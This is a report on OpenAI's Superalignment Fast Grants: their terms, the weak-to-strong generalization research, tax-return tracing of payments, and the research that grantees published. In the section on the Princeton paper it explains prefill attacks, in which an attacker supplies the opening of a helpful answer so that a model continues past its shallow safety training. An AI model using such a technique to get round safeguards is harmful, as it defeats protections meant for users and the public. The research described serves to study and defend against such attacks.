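# OpenAI's $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants and what became of them

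## What did OpenAI promise in December 2023?

On 14 December 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million research funding programme, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. The money was for researchers outside OpenAI who would work on keeping future AI systems safe and under human direction when those systems are much more capable than people. At least $4.9 million can be traced to named recipients. The rest cannot be traced from the tax filings examined, so OpenAI may have paid it in a way that those filings do not itemise, or may not have paid it.

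"Superalignment" is OpenAI's word for the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend, and also for its project on that problem. The project began in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problem and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 and, according to Fortune (2024), never gave it anything close to that share.

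### The problem

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the post that announced the programme, illustrates the problem with a future model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. In *The research problem*, on the programme's website, the model has also invented the programming language. No person could reliably judge whether such code follows the instructions or is safe to run. Asking the model would not settle this, because the person could not check its answer either.

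This difficulty directly affects how developers train assistants such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several responses to the same request and mark the ones they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjust the assistant so that its responses score highly with the reward model. This works tolerably well as long as people can tell whether a response is good. Once they cannot, the reward model learns their mistakes along with their preferences, and the assistant learns from both.

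It is less clear how certain OpenAI was of this. In July 2023 it wrote that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence", but in the December announcement it wrote only that they "may no longer be sufficient". The later wording is easier to defend, because nobody had a superhuman model to try RLHF on. OpenAI was optimistic about a solution in both posts, and in the December one it described the field as full of "low-hanging fruit" for newcomers.

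### The terms of the grants

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year Superalignment Fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants didn't need to have worked on alignment before, and OpenAI said it was actively looking for people who hadn't. Applications were due by 18 February 2024, and OpenAI promised to reply within four weeks of the deadline.

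The announcement named three research directions in particular:

- weak-to-strong generalization, or how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor;
- interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, with an "AI lie detector" as one possible use;
- scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the outputs of other AI systems on complex tasks.

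OpenAI followed these with an open-ended list that included honesty, robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail, evaluation methods, and "chain-of-thought faithfulness" (whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning that produces its answer). Most technical AI safety work would fit somewhere on this list, so the stated scope does little to show whether a given grant was what OpenAI had in mind.

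OpenAI had settled on the final sum only days earlier. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk dated 9 December, the OpenAI researcher Collin Burns described $7 million in grants and, separately, more than $2 million in prizes for the best work following up the team's first paper (Burns, 2023). According to a note on the transcript, OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved their money into the Fast Grants. Some of the $10 million was therefore first meant to reward finished work on one of the research directions, but was then offered as upfront funding for work on any of them.

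OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* limited what universities could charge for overheads to 10% of a project's direct costs. OpenAI aimed to complete its checks, sign an agreement and transfer the funds within a month of preliminary approval. Allowing four weeks for the initial reply, most grantees would have been paid by about mid-April 2024, a month before the Superalignment team was disbanded. Some multi-year grants, however, could be paid annually, with a light progress review before each payment, and their later instalments would have fallen due after the team was gone.

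In the programme's FAQ, OpenAI asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and expected them to publish their results, or otherwise make them public, at the end of the grant. Universities would generally receive the money as a "gift", which usually carries fewer conditions than a research contract. OpenAI preferred to pay the computing half of the fellowship directly to students so that students, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

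In the same FAQ, OpenAI also said it would invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and others in the field. It was less definite about office hours, which it "planned" to hold. The fellowship was initially for one year, and OpenAI hoped to continue it if it went well, so ending it after a single round would not break a commitment. Failing to award the $10 million would, because the announcement stated that amount without any such condition.

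The OpenAI announcement lists eighteen contributors in non-alphabetical order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a member of the Superalignment team, is first, and Leike is second. The list also includes Sutskever, Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Sherry Lachman, Aleksander Madry, Nat McAleese and William Saunders. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his personal site, For Our Posterity, Aschenbrenner wrote that he was "excited to have made this happen" and thanked Schmidt for the support. His statement is consistent with his being listed first, although neither source describes who did what.

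### The paper released the same day

OpenAI announced the grants alongside the Superalignment team's first paper. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a post about the paper, presented the $10 million and a release of open-source code as ways to start more research in the area. Burns also encouraged this research in the talk, saying that the experiments needed little computing power and no background in alignment, and were closer to ordinary machine-learning research than anything else in the field was.

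The paper starts from an obstacle. Researchers want to know what happens when people supervise a system smarter than themselves, and no such system existed for them to study. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small AI model and the superhuman system with a large one. The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task with correct labels, then have it label new examples. These "weak labels" contain the small model's mistakes.
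2. Train a large model on the weak labels and test it against the correct answers. This gives the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train the same large model on correct labels. Its score is the "strong ceiling", an estimate of what the model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

In the best-known version, the student is GPT-4 and the supervisor is a model from the same family that is about as capable as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The computing power used to train the models in the experiments ranged over seven orders of magnitude. The student might just learn to copy the supervisor, because its training rewards it for reproducing the supervisor's labels, errors included. But a large model has already acquired most of the relevant abilities from its general training, so even poor labels might be enough to indicate which task it should apply them to.

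To measure where the student ends up between these two outcomes, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of test questions right, roughly the figure Burns gave in the talk for one task, and GPT-4 trained on correct labels gets 90%. The gap is 30 points. If GPT-4 trained on the small model's weak labels gets 75%, it has recovered 15 of those points, so the PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. Because PGR is a relative measure, a student with a high value can still make many errors. With the same endpoints, a student with a PGR of 80% scores 84%, so it gets 16 questions in a hundred wrong, compared with 10 for GPT-4 trained on correct labels.

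### Results by task

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different margins.

The best results came from 22 standard language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which the researchers turned into two-way choices. With no special method, Burns and colleagues recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% with the largest students. They then added a term to the training objective, the "auxiliary confidence loss", which rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the weak supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly worsened smaller students' results and did not help on some datasets.

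In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, which is a bad sign for supervising ever larger models. Results improved when the small model supervised a somewhat larger one, which supervised a larger one again, and so on up to the largest. This "bootstrapping", an old idea in alignment, helped the largest students most. In preliminary tests it brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on the last task, reward modelling.

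That task used OpenAI's data from training ChatGPT, and the student had to predict which of two responses people preferred. Recovery was usually only about 10% and almost never passed 20%. Further training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added roughly 10 to 20 points. The researchers could reach 30 to 40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but they found that moment by looking at the correct answers, which a real supervisor of a superhuman system would not have.

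The last result arguably matters most, because RLHF uses the reward model to bring human judgement into the assistant's training. Burns said much the same in the talk, and called good generalization on such tasks a "totally open problem". At the top of its post, OpenAI wrote that a GPT-2-level model can draw out most of GPT-4's capabilities. That summary is fair for the language tasks but does not hold for reward modelling, as OpenAI acknowledged further down.

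### The limits the researchers stated

Burns and colleagues described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. They gave two reasons why the experiment may be easier than the real problem.

One difference is that a future system may find it easy to imitate its human supervisors. So much of its training data comes from people that it will probably be very good at predicting what they would say, mistakes included. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice in predicting small models, and larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did. Even so, the researchers saw some copying. On reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had finished one pass through the training data, as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

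The other is what they called pretraining leakage. GPT-4's training text contains a lot of human work on tasks like those in the tests, so the student had in a sense already been trained on good examples of them. A superhuman system would have no examples of superhuman work to train on, and abilities it developed in other ways might be harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise newer vision models that had been trained without classification labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet, which is somewhat reassuring, though classifying images is very different from judging a million lines of code.

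Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, which nobody has in the situation that motivates the research. No improvement in PGR would remove this difficulty. When an audience member raised it with Burns, he agreed that it was an important question without an obvious answer. He suggested testing whether the supervisor's labels are compatible with several quite different ways of generalizing, in which case nobody should trust the result, but he left that work for later.

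All these figures describe models from 2023. Later theory has made the conditions for success more precise, but not much easier to meet. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong model's error in classification tasks, and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model must generalize well, with confidence that matches its accuracy, and the strong model must not train too long on the weak labels. The first condition is hard to meet if the weak supervisor is a person looking at code that no person can follow.

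## Who paid for the grants, and who received them?

The clearest record of the payments is in the tax returns of the OpenAI nonprofit, the charity that controls the OpenAI business. Schedule I of its public annual return, Form 990 (*Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*), lists each US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000, with the amount and purpose. In the 2024 return, 14 of the 22 entries on that schedule have the purpose "Superalignment Research Grant". These grants went to 13 institutions and total $4,927,000, a little under half of the $10 million that OpenAI had announced.

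| Recipient | Payment |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute (Chicago) | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan (first payment) | $170,000 |
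| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
| University of Michigan (second payment) | $102,000 |
| Total | $4,927,000 |

Every payment was within the announced range, but most were near the bottom of it. Half were for $200,000 or less, and none reached half of the $2 million maximum. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the total. Twelve of the 13 recipients are universities or academic institutes, and the other is EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group best known for releasing open language models.

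Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly $150,000, the value of one Superalignment Fellowship. These payments may well be fellowships, but the return doesn't show whether they are, because OpenAI gave all 14 payments the same label.

The Superalignment grants made up about 65% of what the nonprofit gave away in 2024. Most of the rest went to the AI Safety Fund, a separate programme discussed below, and to projects on education, farming and economic opportunity. One other payment for safety research, $333,333 to the San Francisco nonprofit Center for AI Safety, does not belong in the table because it looks like an instalment of an older commitment. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the center had received the same sum for the same purpose a year earlier, before the Fast Grants application deadline.

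OpenAI supplied these figures itself. Sam Altman, its chief executive, signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025 under penalty of perjury. OpenAI reported that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed the nonprofit's accounts for that year but had not audited them. The figures are at least consistent with one another. The 22 grants add up to $7,610,333, which matches the total for grants elsewhere on the form, and the nonprofit's cash fell from $20.7 million to $14.1 million over the year. OpenAI also reported no grants payable at the end of December. This all suggests that the money had left the nonprofit's account by then.

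Form 990 covers a whole year and gives no dates for individual grants, so the 2024 payments may have come before or after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team that May.

### The $5 million gift

The nonprofit had little income of its own in these years. *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's database of charity tax returns, lists the contributions it received each year since 2016. They peaked at $49.9 million in 2018 and fell to $3,066 in 2021. Since then, they have been large only in 2023.

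| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | $1,611 | $5,023,159 | $4,433 |
| Investment income | $42,874 | $340,089 | $686,838 |
| Grants paid | $363,333 | $2,641,712 | $7,610,333 |
| Superalignment grants | none | none | $4,927,000 |
| Net assets at year end | $18,635,938 | $21,132,340 | $14,048,303 |

The Superalignment grants account for almost all of the increase in grants between 2023 and 2024. Their total is within $100,000 of the contributions the nonprofit received in 2023.

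Eric Schmidt is the obvious candidate for the donor, because OpenAI had named him as its partner in the programme. A commenter replying to Yadav's post about the grants on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that "at least half the funding" came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the programme. Half of $10 million is $5 million, which matches the amount of the gift, and a gift in 2023 fits an announcement in December of that year. But the commenter gave no source, and the matching amount does not establish that Schmidt was the donor.

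OpenAI had to report its large donors for 2023 on Schedule B of the same form. The public copy has a single entry, with the word "restricted" in place of the donor's name and the amount. So only one donor gave more than the reporting threshold, which was at most about $100,000 that year. Nearly all of the $5 million probably came from that donor.

The donor was not OpenAI's own business. For both years, OpenAI answered "No" to the questions about gifts and other transfers of cash from related organisations. It reported, without giving an amount, that a related company had reimbursed some of the nonprofit's expenses in 2024. The reimbursement cannot have covered much of the grants, because the nonprofit's net assets fell by $7.1 million that year, close to the amount it gave away.

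Two details in the 2023 return are less consistent with a Schmidt gift. A charity normally reports the unspent part of a gift made for a particular purpose as "net assets with donor restrictions". The nonprofit had paid no Superalignment grants by the end of 2023, so a gift tied to the programme should have appeared there in full. OpenAI left that line blank and reported all $21.1 million of the nonprofit's net assets as unrestricted. The donor may never have formally tied the gift to the grants, OpenAI may have classified it wrongly, or the gift may have been for something else.

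The second detail is in Schedule A, where a charity has to show that it has broad public support. It adds up each donor's contributions over five years and subtracts whatever exceeds 2% of its total support, unless the donor is a government body or is itself a publicly supported charity. OpenAI entered zero as the amount to subtract for 2023, when the 2% limit was about $836,000 and a $5 million gift from a person or a private foundation would have required it to subtract more than $4 million.

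If the zero is right, the money reached the nonprofit through a publicly supported charity. Schmidt could still be the original source, for example through a donor-advised fund, a common route in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends where it should go. But the zero may be a mistake. It covers all five years, so if correct, it would also mean that almost none of the $33.6 million the nonprofit received in 2019 came in large gifts from people or private foundations.

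Schmidt's foundations file returns as well. ProPublica reports that one of them, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, made charitable disbursements of $254.7 million in 2023 and $315.9 million in 2024. A $5 million gift to OpenAI would be too small to detect in those totals. Private foundations itemise their grants in their full return, Form 990-PF, so the fund's 2023 form would show any direct gift it made that year. It would not show a gift from Schmidt personally or through a donor-advised fund.

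Schmidt is the most likely source of the $5 million. He was the only outside partner OpenAI named, and the nonprofit received no other large contribution between 2021 and 2024. The payments that can be traced total slightly less than $5 million, so if he gave that money, OpenAI's own share of the programme is the part missing from the returns. This is partly a matter of bookkeeping, because the nonprofit already had $18.6 million in net assets before 2023 and nobody can say which dollars went to Carnegie Mellon. Still, the money it received in 2023 was enough to cover the Superalignment grants it paid in 2024.

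### The AI Safety Fund and the misdated payments

The nonprofit's largest payment in 2024 was $1 million to an organisation called Meridian Prime. OpenAI gave the payment's purpose as "AI Safety Fund", which is a separate programme of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The payment therefore does not account for any of the missing half of the Fast Grants.

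The two are easy to confuse. The four companies announced the fund in October 2023, seven weeks before the Fast Grants. It was also worth a little over $10 million, and OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) named Schmidt among its philanthropic backers, along with Jaan Tallinn and two foundations. But the fund had several corporate donors and a narrower purpose, mainly to support new ways of evaluating advanced models and red teaming, in which testers probe a system for harmful capabilities and other weaknesses.

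The Meridian Institute, not OpenAI, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was winding down and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 new recipients, which had received more than $5 million between them. They include Apollo Research, the California Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto, but none of the 13 institutions that received Superalignment grants. The similar names suggest that Meridian Prime is connected to the Meridian Institute, but the purpose OpenAI wrote on the return is stronger evidence that the $1 million was for the fund.

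Readers who compare grant databases with OpenAI's returns could also count the same grants twice. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a grant-search site, dates its latest OpenAI figures to fiscal year 2025, but they include $1,000,000 for Meridian Prime and grants of $950,000 and $524,000, all of which match the 2024 return. The page also dates the grants to the Center for AI Safety to 2024 and 2025, although OpenAI reported them for 2023 and 2024. Kindora's dates seem to be a year late throughout, perhaps because OpenAI signs each return in November of the following year.

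### The other $5 million

With these payments set aside, $5,073,000 of the announced $10 million is still unaccounted for. The grants listed on Schedule I make up all of the nonprofit's grant spending in 2024, so it did not pay the missing money that year in amounts too small to list. OpenAI also reported zero grants to individuals and foreign recipients for 2024. Those zeros appear to be real answers, since for 2023 it reported $106,000 in grants to an individual in the United States and $326,046 to recipients in Europe and East Asia. Any Fast Grants to individuals or to institutions abroad must therefore have come from another payer or in another year.

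The other possible payer is OpenAI's for-profit business, which does not have to publish a list of its grants. In the 2023 return, OpenAI said its for-profit companies had provided more than $15 million in grants and API credits (prepaid use of its models) for nonprofits, social benefit organisations and research sponsorships. It did not say how much of this was cash.

OpenAI preferred to pay the computing half of each fellowship directly to students, but the nonprofit paid no individuals in 2024. If OpenAI did pay students directly that year, the money came from elsewhere, which also suggests that the business provided some of the funding. These payments are unlikely to explain the whole $5,073,000 gap, which would cover the computing half of about 67 fellowships at $75,000 per student, or only about 33 fellowships in full.

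Another possibility is that multi-year grants had later instalments. If each of the 14 payments was the first of two equal instalments, the total would be $9,854,000, close to the $10 million promised. This may be a coincidence. OpenAI did not describe the payments as first halves, and a one-year fellowship would not normally have a second instalment.

The nonprofit had no grants payable at the end of 2024, but this is only weak evidence that it wasn't paying the grants in instalments. A charity generally records a promised grant as a debt only once the promise is unconditional, and OpenAI had planned to review progress before each annual payment, so later instalments may not have counted as debts yet. The nonprofit also had enough money to pay more, with $14.1 million in cash at the end of the year.

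Schmidt's organisations might have paid some grantees directly, which would explain why the nonprofit received only about half of the money. Direct payments seem less likely if the forum commenter was right that OpenAI administered the whole programme.

Finally, OpenAI may never have awarded the rest. It had dissolved the team behind the programme, and programmes can stall after that. But the nonprofit's returns are poor evidence for this explanation, because they would look the same if the business had paid the other half.

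Some evidence would distinguish between these explanations. A Fast Grant paid in 2024 to anyone outside the 13 institutions would show that the nonprofit was not the only payer. Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, so such a grant should be mentioned there. University award records would be more precise because they normally list the payer, amount and dates. Four of the recipients (Berkeley, Michigan, Texas and Virginia) are public universities, and outsiders can request many of their records under state law.

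Any second instalments should appear in the nonprofit's return for 2025, which is due by mid-November 2026 if OpenAI took the usual extension. The full returns of Schmidt's foundations would show any grants that they paid directly. It would be much harder to establish that OpenAI never awarded the money, because the company would have to provide a complete list of recipients and payers or state that it had awarded less than $10 million.

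## What research did the grants pay for?

The nonprofit's 2024 return lists institutions but not researchers or projects, so the research has to be identified from what grantees and their universities have published. A search of those publications found four explicit links to the programme.

The University of Virginia announced a grant to Yu Meng, a computer scientist there. Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda of Princeton acknowledge "a Superalignment Fast Grant from OpenAI" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a paper on training models with easy problems so that they can solve hard ones, credits the programme with supporting the work as a whole. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), one of the many authors, identified only as RS, acknowledges an OpenAI Superalignment grant and support from Stanford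 Data Science.

Virginia, Princeton and Stanford are all on the nonprofit's list of 13 recipient institutions. None of the four links points to a payment outside that list, so the links do not help explain the missing half of the money.

### What the acknowledgements can show

An acknowledgement is good evidence that someone received a grant, but much weaker evidence that the grant paid for the paper. Qi also held a Princeton fellowship, and the project used computing clusters at Princeton and the Center for AI Safety. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* had support from a Microsoft research initiative, and individual authors thank Google, the US National Science Foundation and Convergent Research. The governance paper lists even more funders, and RS's grant may have supported RS's research in general. None of the three acknowledgements gives an amount.

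The dates are a bigger problem. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* first appeared in March 2024, within weeks of the application deadline, so the grant almost certainly did not prompt it, although it may have paid for revisions. The Princeton paper followed in June and the governance paper in July. If OpenAI kept to its timetable and paid most grantees by mid-April, the Princeton researchers had the money for about two months before their paper came out. OpenAI seems to have funded people who were already doing this kind of research. That is a reasonable way to spend a fast grant, but it makes it hard to tell from these papers what the money added.

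No known evaluation of the programme settles the matter. OpenAI also set grantees few formal targets. It asked them mainly for "great technical research", along with quarterly emails and published results, so there is no list of agreed results to compare with what they produced.

### Learning from easy problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* is the closest of the three papers to the problem that motivated the programme. Burns and colleagues had given a strong model unreliable labels. Here the researchers gave models reliable supervision, but only on problems easy enough for people to supervise, then tested them on harder ones.

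Their main experiments used MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5:

1. Train a "generator", a model that writes solutions, on problems from levels 1 to 3.
2. Train an "evaluator", a reward model that scores solutions, on easy problems only. The main version scores each step of a solution as well as its result.
3. Have the generator attempt problems from levels 4 and 5, and use the evaluator either to choose among its attempts or to reward it during further training.

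The hypothesis is that a model's ability to judge solutions generalizes to harder problems than its ability to produce them. A model trained only on easy problems may be unable to solve a hard one reliably, yet still recognize a bad step in a solution.

Choosing among attempts worked well. The researchers tried taking the single attempt with the highest score, and they tried weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Weighted voting did better. It also beat a simple majority vote, by a wider margin on harder problems. The researchers suspected that picking the single highest score made the system too vulnerable to the evaluator's mistakes.

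They also varied the size of the two models. An evaluator with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) greatly improved a generator with 7 billion. A 7-billion evaluator also improved a 34-billion generator, which is more relevant to supervising stronger systems.

Further training gave a less encouraging result. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 7-billion-parameter generator solved after ordinary fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. PRM800K and MetaMath are the fine-tuning datasets. In the rows marked "all problems", the generator was also trained on hard problems, and only the evaluator scored its solutions to them.

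| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, fine-tuning only | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
| PRM800K, PPO on easy problems | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K, PPO on all problems | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, fine-tuning only | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| MetaMath, PPO on easy problems | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| MetaMath, PPO on all problems | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

The best overall score was 34.0%, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier system trained on problems of every level. But most of the improvement came on easy problems. With MetaMath, reinforcement learning added 9.7 percentage points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones. Practising on hard problems accounts for at most 0.7 of that 1.1, because the last row also adds step-by-step scoring.

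With another training method, iterative DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, including hard problems in the training made the generator worse at them. Its accuracy on hard problems started at 14.9%, rose to 16.0% after training on easy problems alone, and fell to 10.7% after training on both. An evaluator trained on easy problems can evidently help pick out good answers even when its feedback is poor for training the generator.

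The researchers found a similar benefit from choosing among attempts at programming problems. They trained the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama and a reward model of the same size on introductory exercises, then tested them on 100 introductory, 300 interview and 100 competition problems. Under the strict measure of accuracy, the model's default answers were right for 8.0% of all problems, and choosing the best of 16 attempts raised this to 13.0%. The figure rose from 6.0% to 10.7% on interview problems and from 1% to 3% on competition problems, where the gain was only two problems.

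The paper ends by suggesting that such methods could let AI "independently advance knowledge in complex domains", but its results are a long way from that. The hard problems were hard for the models, but people already had correct answers to them, and mathematics and programming are unusually easy to check. The researchers list the narrow range of models, datasets and subjects as limitations. The experiments do support a division of labour in which people carefully supervise the easy cases and a model applies their standards to somewhat harder ones. How much harder is an open question, and the iterative DPO result is a reason to test this separately for each training method.

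### Safety training that stops after a few words

The Princeton paper concerns today's models more than superhuman ones, so it falls under "robustness" on OpenAI's list of topics. Qi, Panda and colleagues concluded that the effect of safety training is often concentrated in the first few tokens of a response. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that a model produces one at a time.

This matters because each token depends on those before it. A model that begins with a refusal will usually go on refusing. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the opening of a helpful answer, and the model continues from there with much less influence from its safety training. Qi and colleagues traced several known failures of safety training to this kind of shortcut and proposed prototype methods for making the training affect more of the response. They acknowledged that their findings could also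 help people who want to break models' safeguards.

Supervision is difficult because a shallow change to a model can look like a thorough one. Someone who asks the model harmful questions will see it refuse in both cases, and more human ratings of ordinary responses would not necessarily reveal the difference.

Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026, when *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compared standard DPO with "Staged-Competence", a method that trains a model in stages. The researchers took 200 unsafe responses and measured, at each position up to the 128th token, how strongly training suppressed the next unsafe token. Across the three models tested, Staged-Competence produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, its average suppression was 9.0 on their scale, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models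 trained with Staged-Competence also resisted prefill attacks better. Standard DPO still had some effect well past the opening, so "shallow" is a matter of degree.

### Later work on weak-to-strong generalization

Research prompted by a grant would more likely have appeared from late 2024 onwards. Two papers from that period continue the work of Burns and colleagues and come from institutions on the nonprofit's list. The programme may have supported them, but a matching institution and subject are weaker evidence than an acknowledgement of funding.

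In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, a paper from EleutherAI, Mallen and Belrose (2024) questioned the original experiment's assumption that the strong model would have only weak labels. In practice, a developer might also be able to afford a few good labels, so they studied how to divide a fixed budget between the two kinds.

Mallen and Belrose set the price of a correct label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents, in an invented currency. The weak labels came from a small model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Llama 3 with 8 billion. They trained the student first on the weak labels and then on a separate set of correct ones, and looked for the mix that gave the highest accuracy, averaged over three language tasks:

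| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

On a very small budget, buying only weak labels worked best, because a handful of good ones was not enough to train on. On a large budget, weak labels were a waste of money, and on budgets in between, the student did best with both kinds. Putting two worked examples before each question raised accuracy at the $65 budget to 75%. The confidence loss, which had helped a lot with GPT-4, did not improve results here, as Burns and colleagues had also found with smaller models.

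Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy after fine-tuning on ten correct examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepted. The researchers cautioned that the service's own optimisations, or the model's earlier training, might explain this. If the pattern holds, a few labels that experts have checked at great expense could be more useful for supervision than many doubtful ones. Mallen and Belrose treat difficult supervision as a problem of cost, with the example of finding subtle security flaws in complex software. But if no person can judge the work at any price, only doubtful labels are available, and there is no trade-off to make between quality and quantity.

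The other paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), addresses why a student would outperform its teacher. Burns and colleagues had suggested that a strong model already has the relevant abilities and that weak labels merely bring them out. The paper proves that the effect can occur even in models with no earlier training, which have no such abilities to bring out. Its authors include Nathan Srebro of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and Sanjeev Arora of Princeton.

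They studied random feature networks, which have two layers. The first layer turns an input into a set of features using random numbers that never change, and training adjusts only how the second layer combines them:

f(x) = u₁σ(w₁·x) + … + uₘσ(wₘ·x)

Here the w's are random and fixed, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the u's are learned. The teacher has few features and learns from correct answers. The student learns only from the teacher's answers, and its one advantage is that it has many more features.

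The explanation turns on when training stops. A student trained in small steps learns some patterns quickly and others slowly. For a very large student that starts from zero, the amount of each pattern it has picked up from the teacher after time t is

student's share = (1 − e^(−λt)) × teacher's share

where λ is large for patterns that the student's features express easily. Suppose, as an invented example, that the correct answer consists entirely of one easy pattern with strength 1. The teacher has learned that pattern at strength 0.9 and has also picked up a spurious one at strength 0.3. Its squared error is 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10. Let λ be 1 for the true pattern and 0.01 for the spurious one, and stop training at t = 5. The student then has about 0.894 of the true pattern and 0.015 of the spurious one, so its squared error is about 0.011. It has removed almost nine-tenths of the teacher's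 error without seeing a single correct answer. If training continues indefinitely, the student learns the spurious pattern too and ends up no better than the teacher.

The example also shows why there are limits, which Medvedev and colleagues proved for their models. The student filters out mistakes that it learns slowly. It copies the teacher's other mistake, giving the true pattern a strength of 0.9, because nothing distinguishes that mistake from the correct answer.

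If a strong model improves on weak labels because it already learned the task in pretraining, better pretraining should help. If it improves by smoothing out irregular errors, it could still learn errors that are simple and consistent, and people make many of those. The theory shows that a student model's success is not, by itself, evidence that it had already learned the task. It does not establish which process explains the GPT-4 results, and both may have contributed.

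Theorists have since extended this approach. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) replaces early stopping with a penalty on large weights and finds that the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's as resources grow. An earlier analysis had found no such advantage in linear regression without the penalty, so the advantage depends on how the student is trained as well as its size. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (October 2026) also has a student learn from a trained teacher's labels. This work makes real progress on the question OpenAI raised in 2023, but in models simple enough for proofs.

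### Support after the award

A limited search found no grantee's account of how OpenAI ran the programme after May 2024, so it is unclear whether the Slack workspace stayed active, the planned office hours took place or any fellowship was renewed. The search also found no researcher publicly identified as a Superalignment Fellow.

OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship for outside safety researchers in April 2026. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and is also open to engineers and practitioners. Its priorities include privacy, misuse and the oversight of AI agents. OpenAI called it a new programme and a pilot, which suggests that it was not the continuation the company had hoped to offer Superalignment Fellows.

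## Were the grants good evidence of a commitment to safety?

The grants clearly count in OpenAI's favour, since at least $4.9 million reached outside safety researchers. Yet OpenAI has seldom cited them to defend its record. Several of its most prominent statements on safety since the grants launched omit them or mention safety funding only in general terms.

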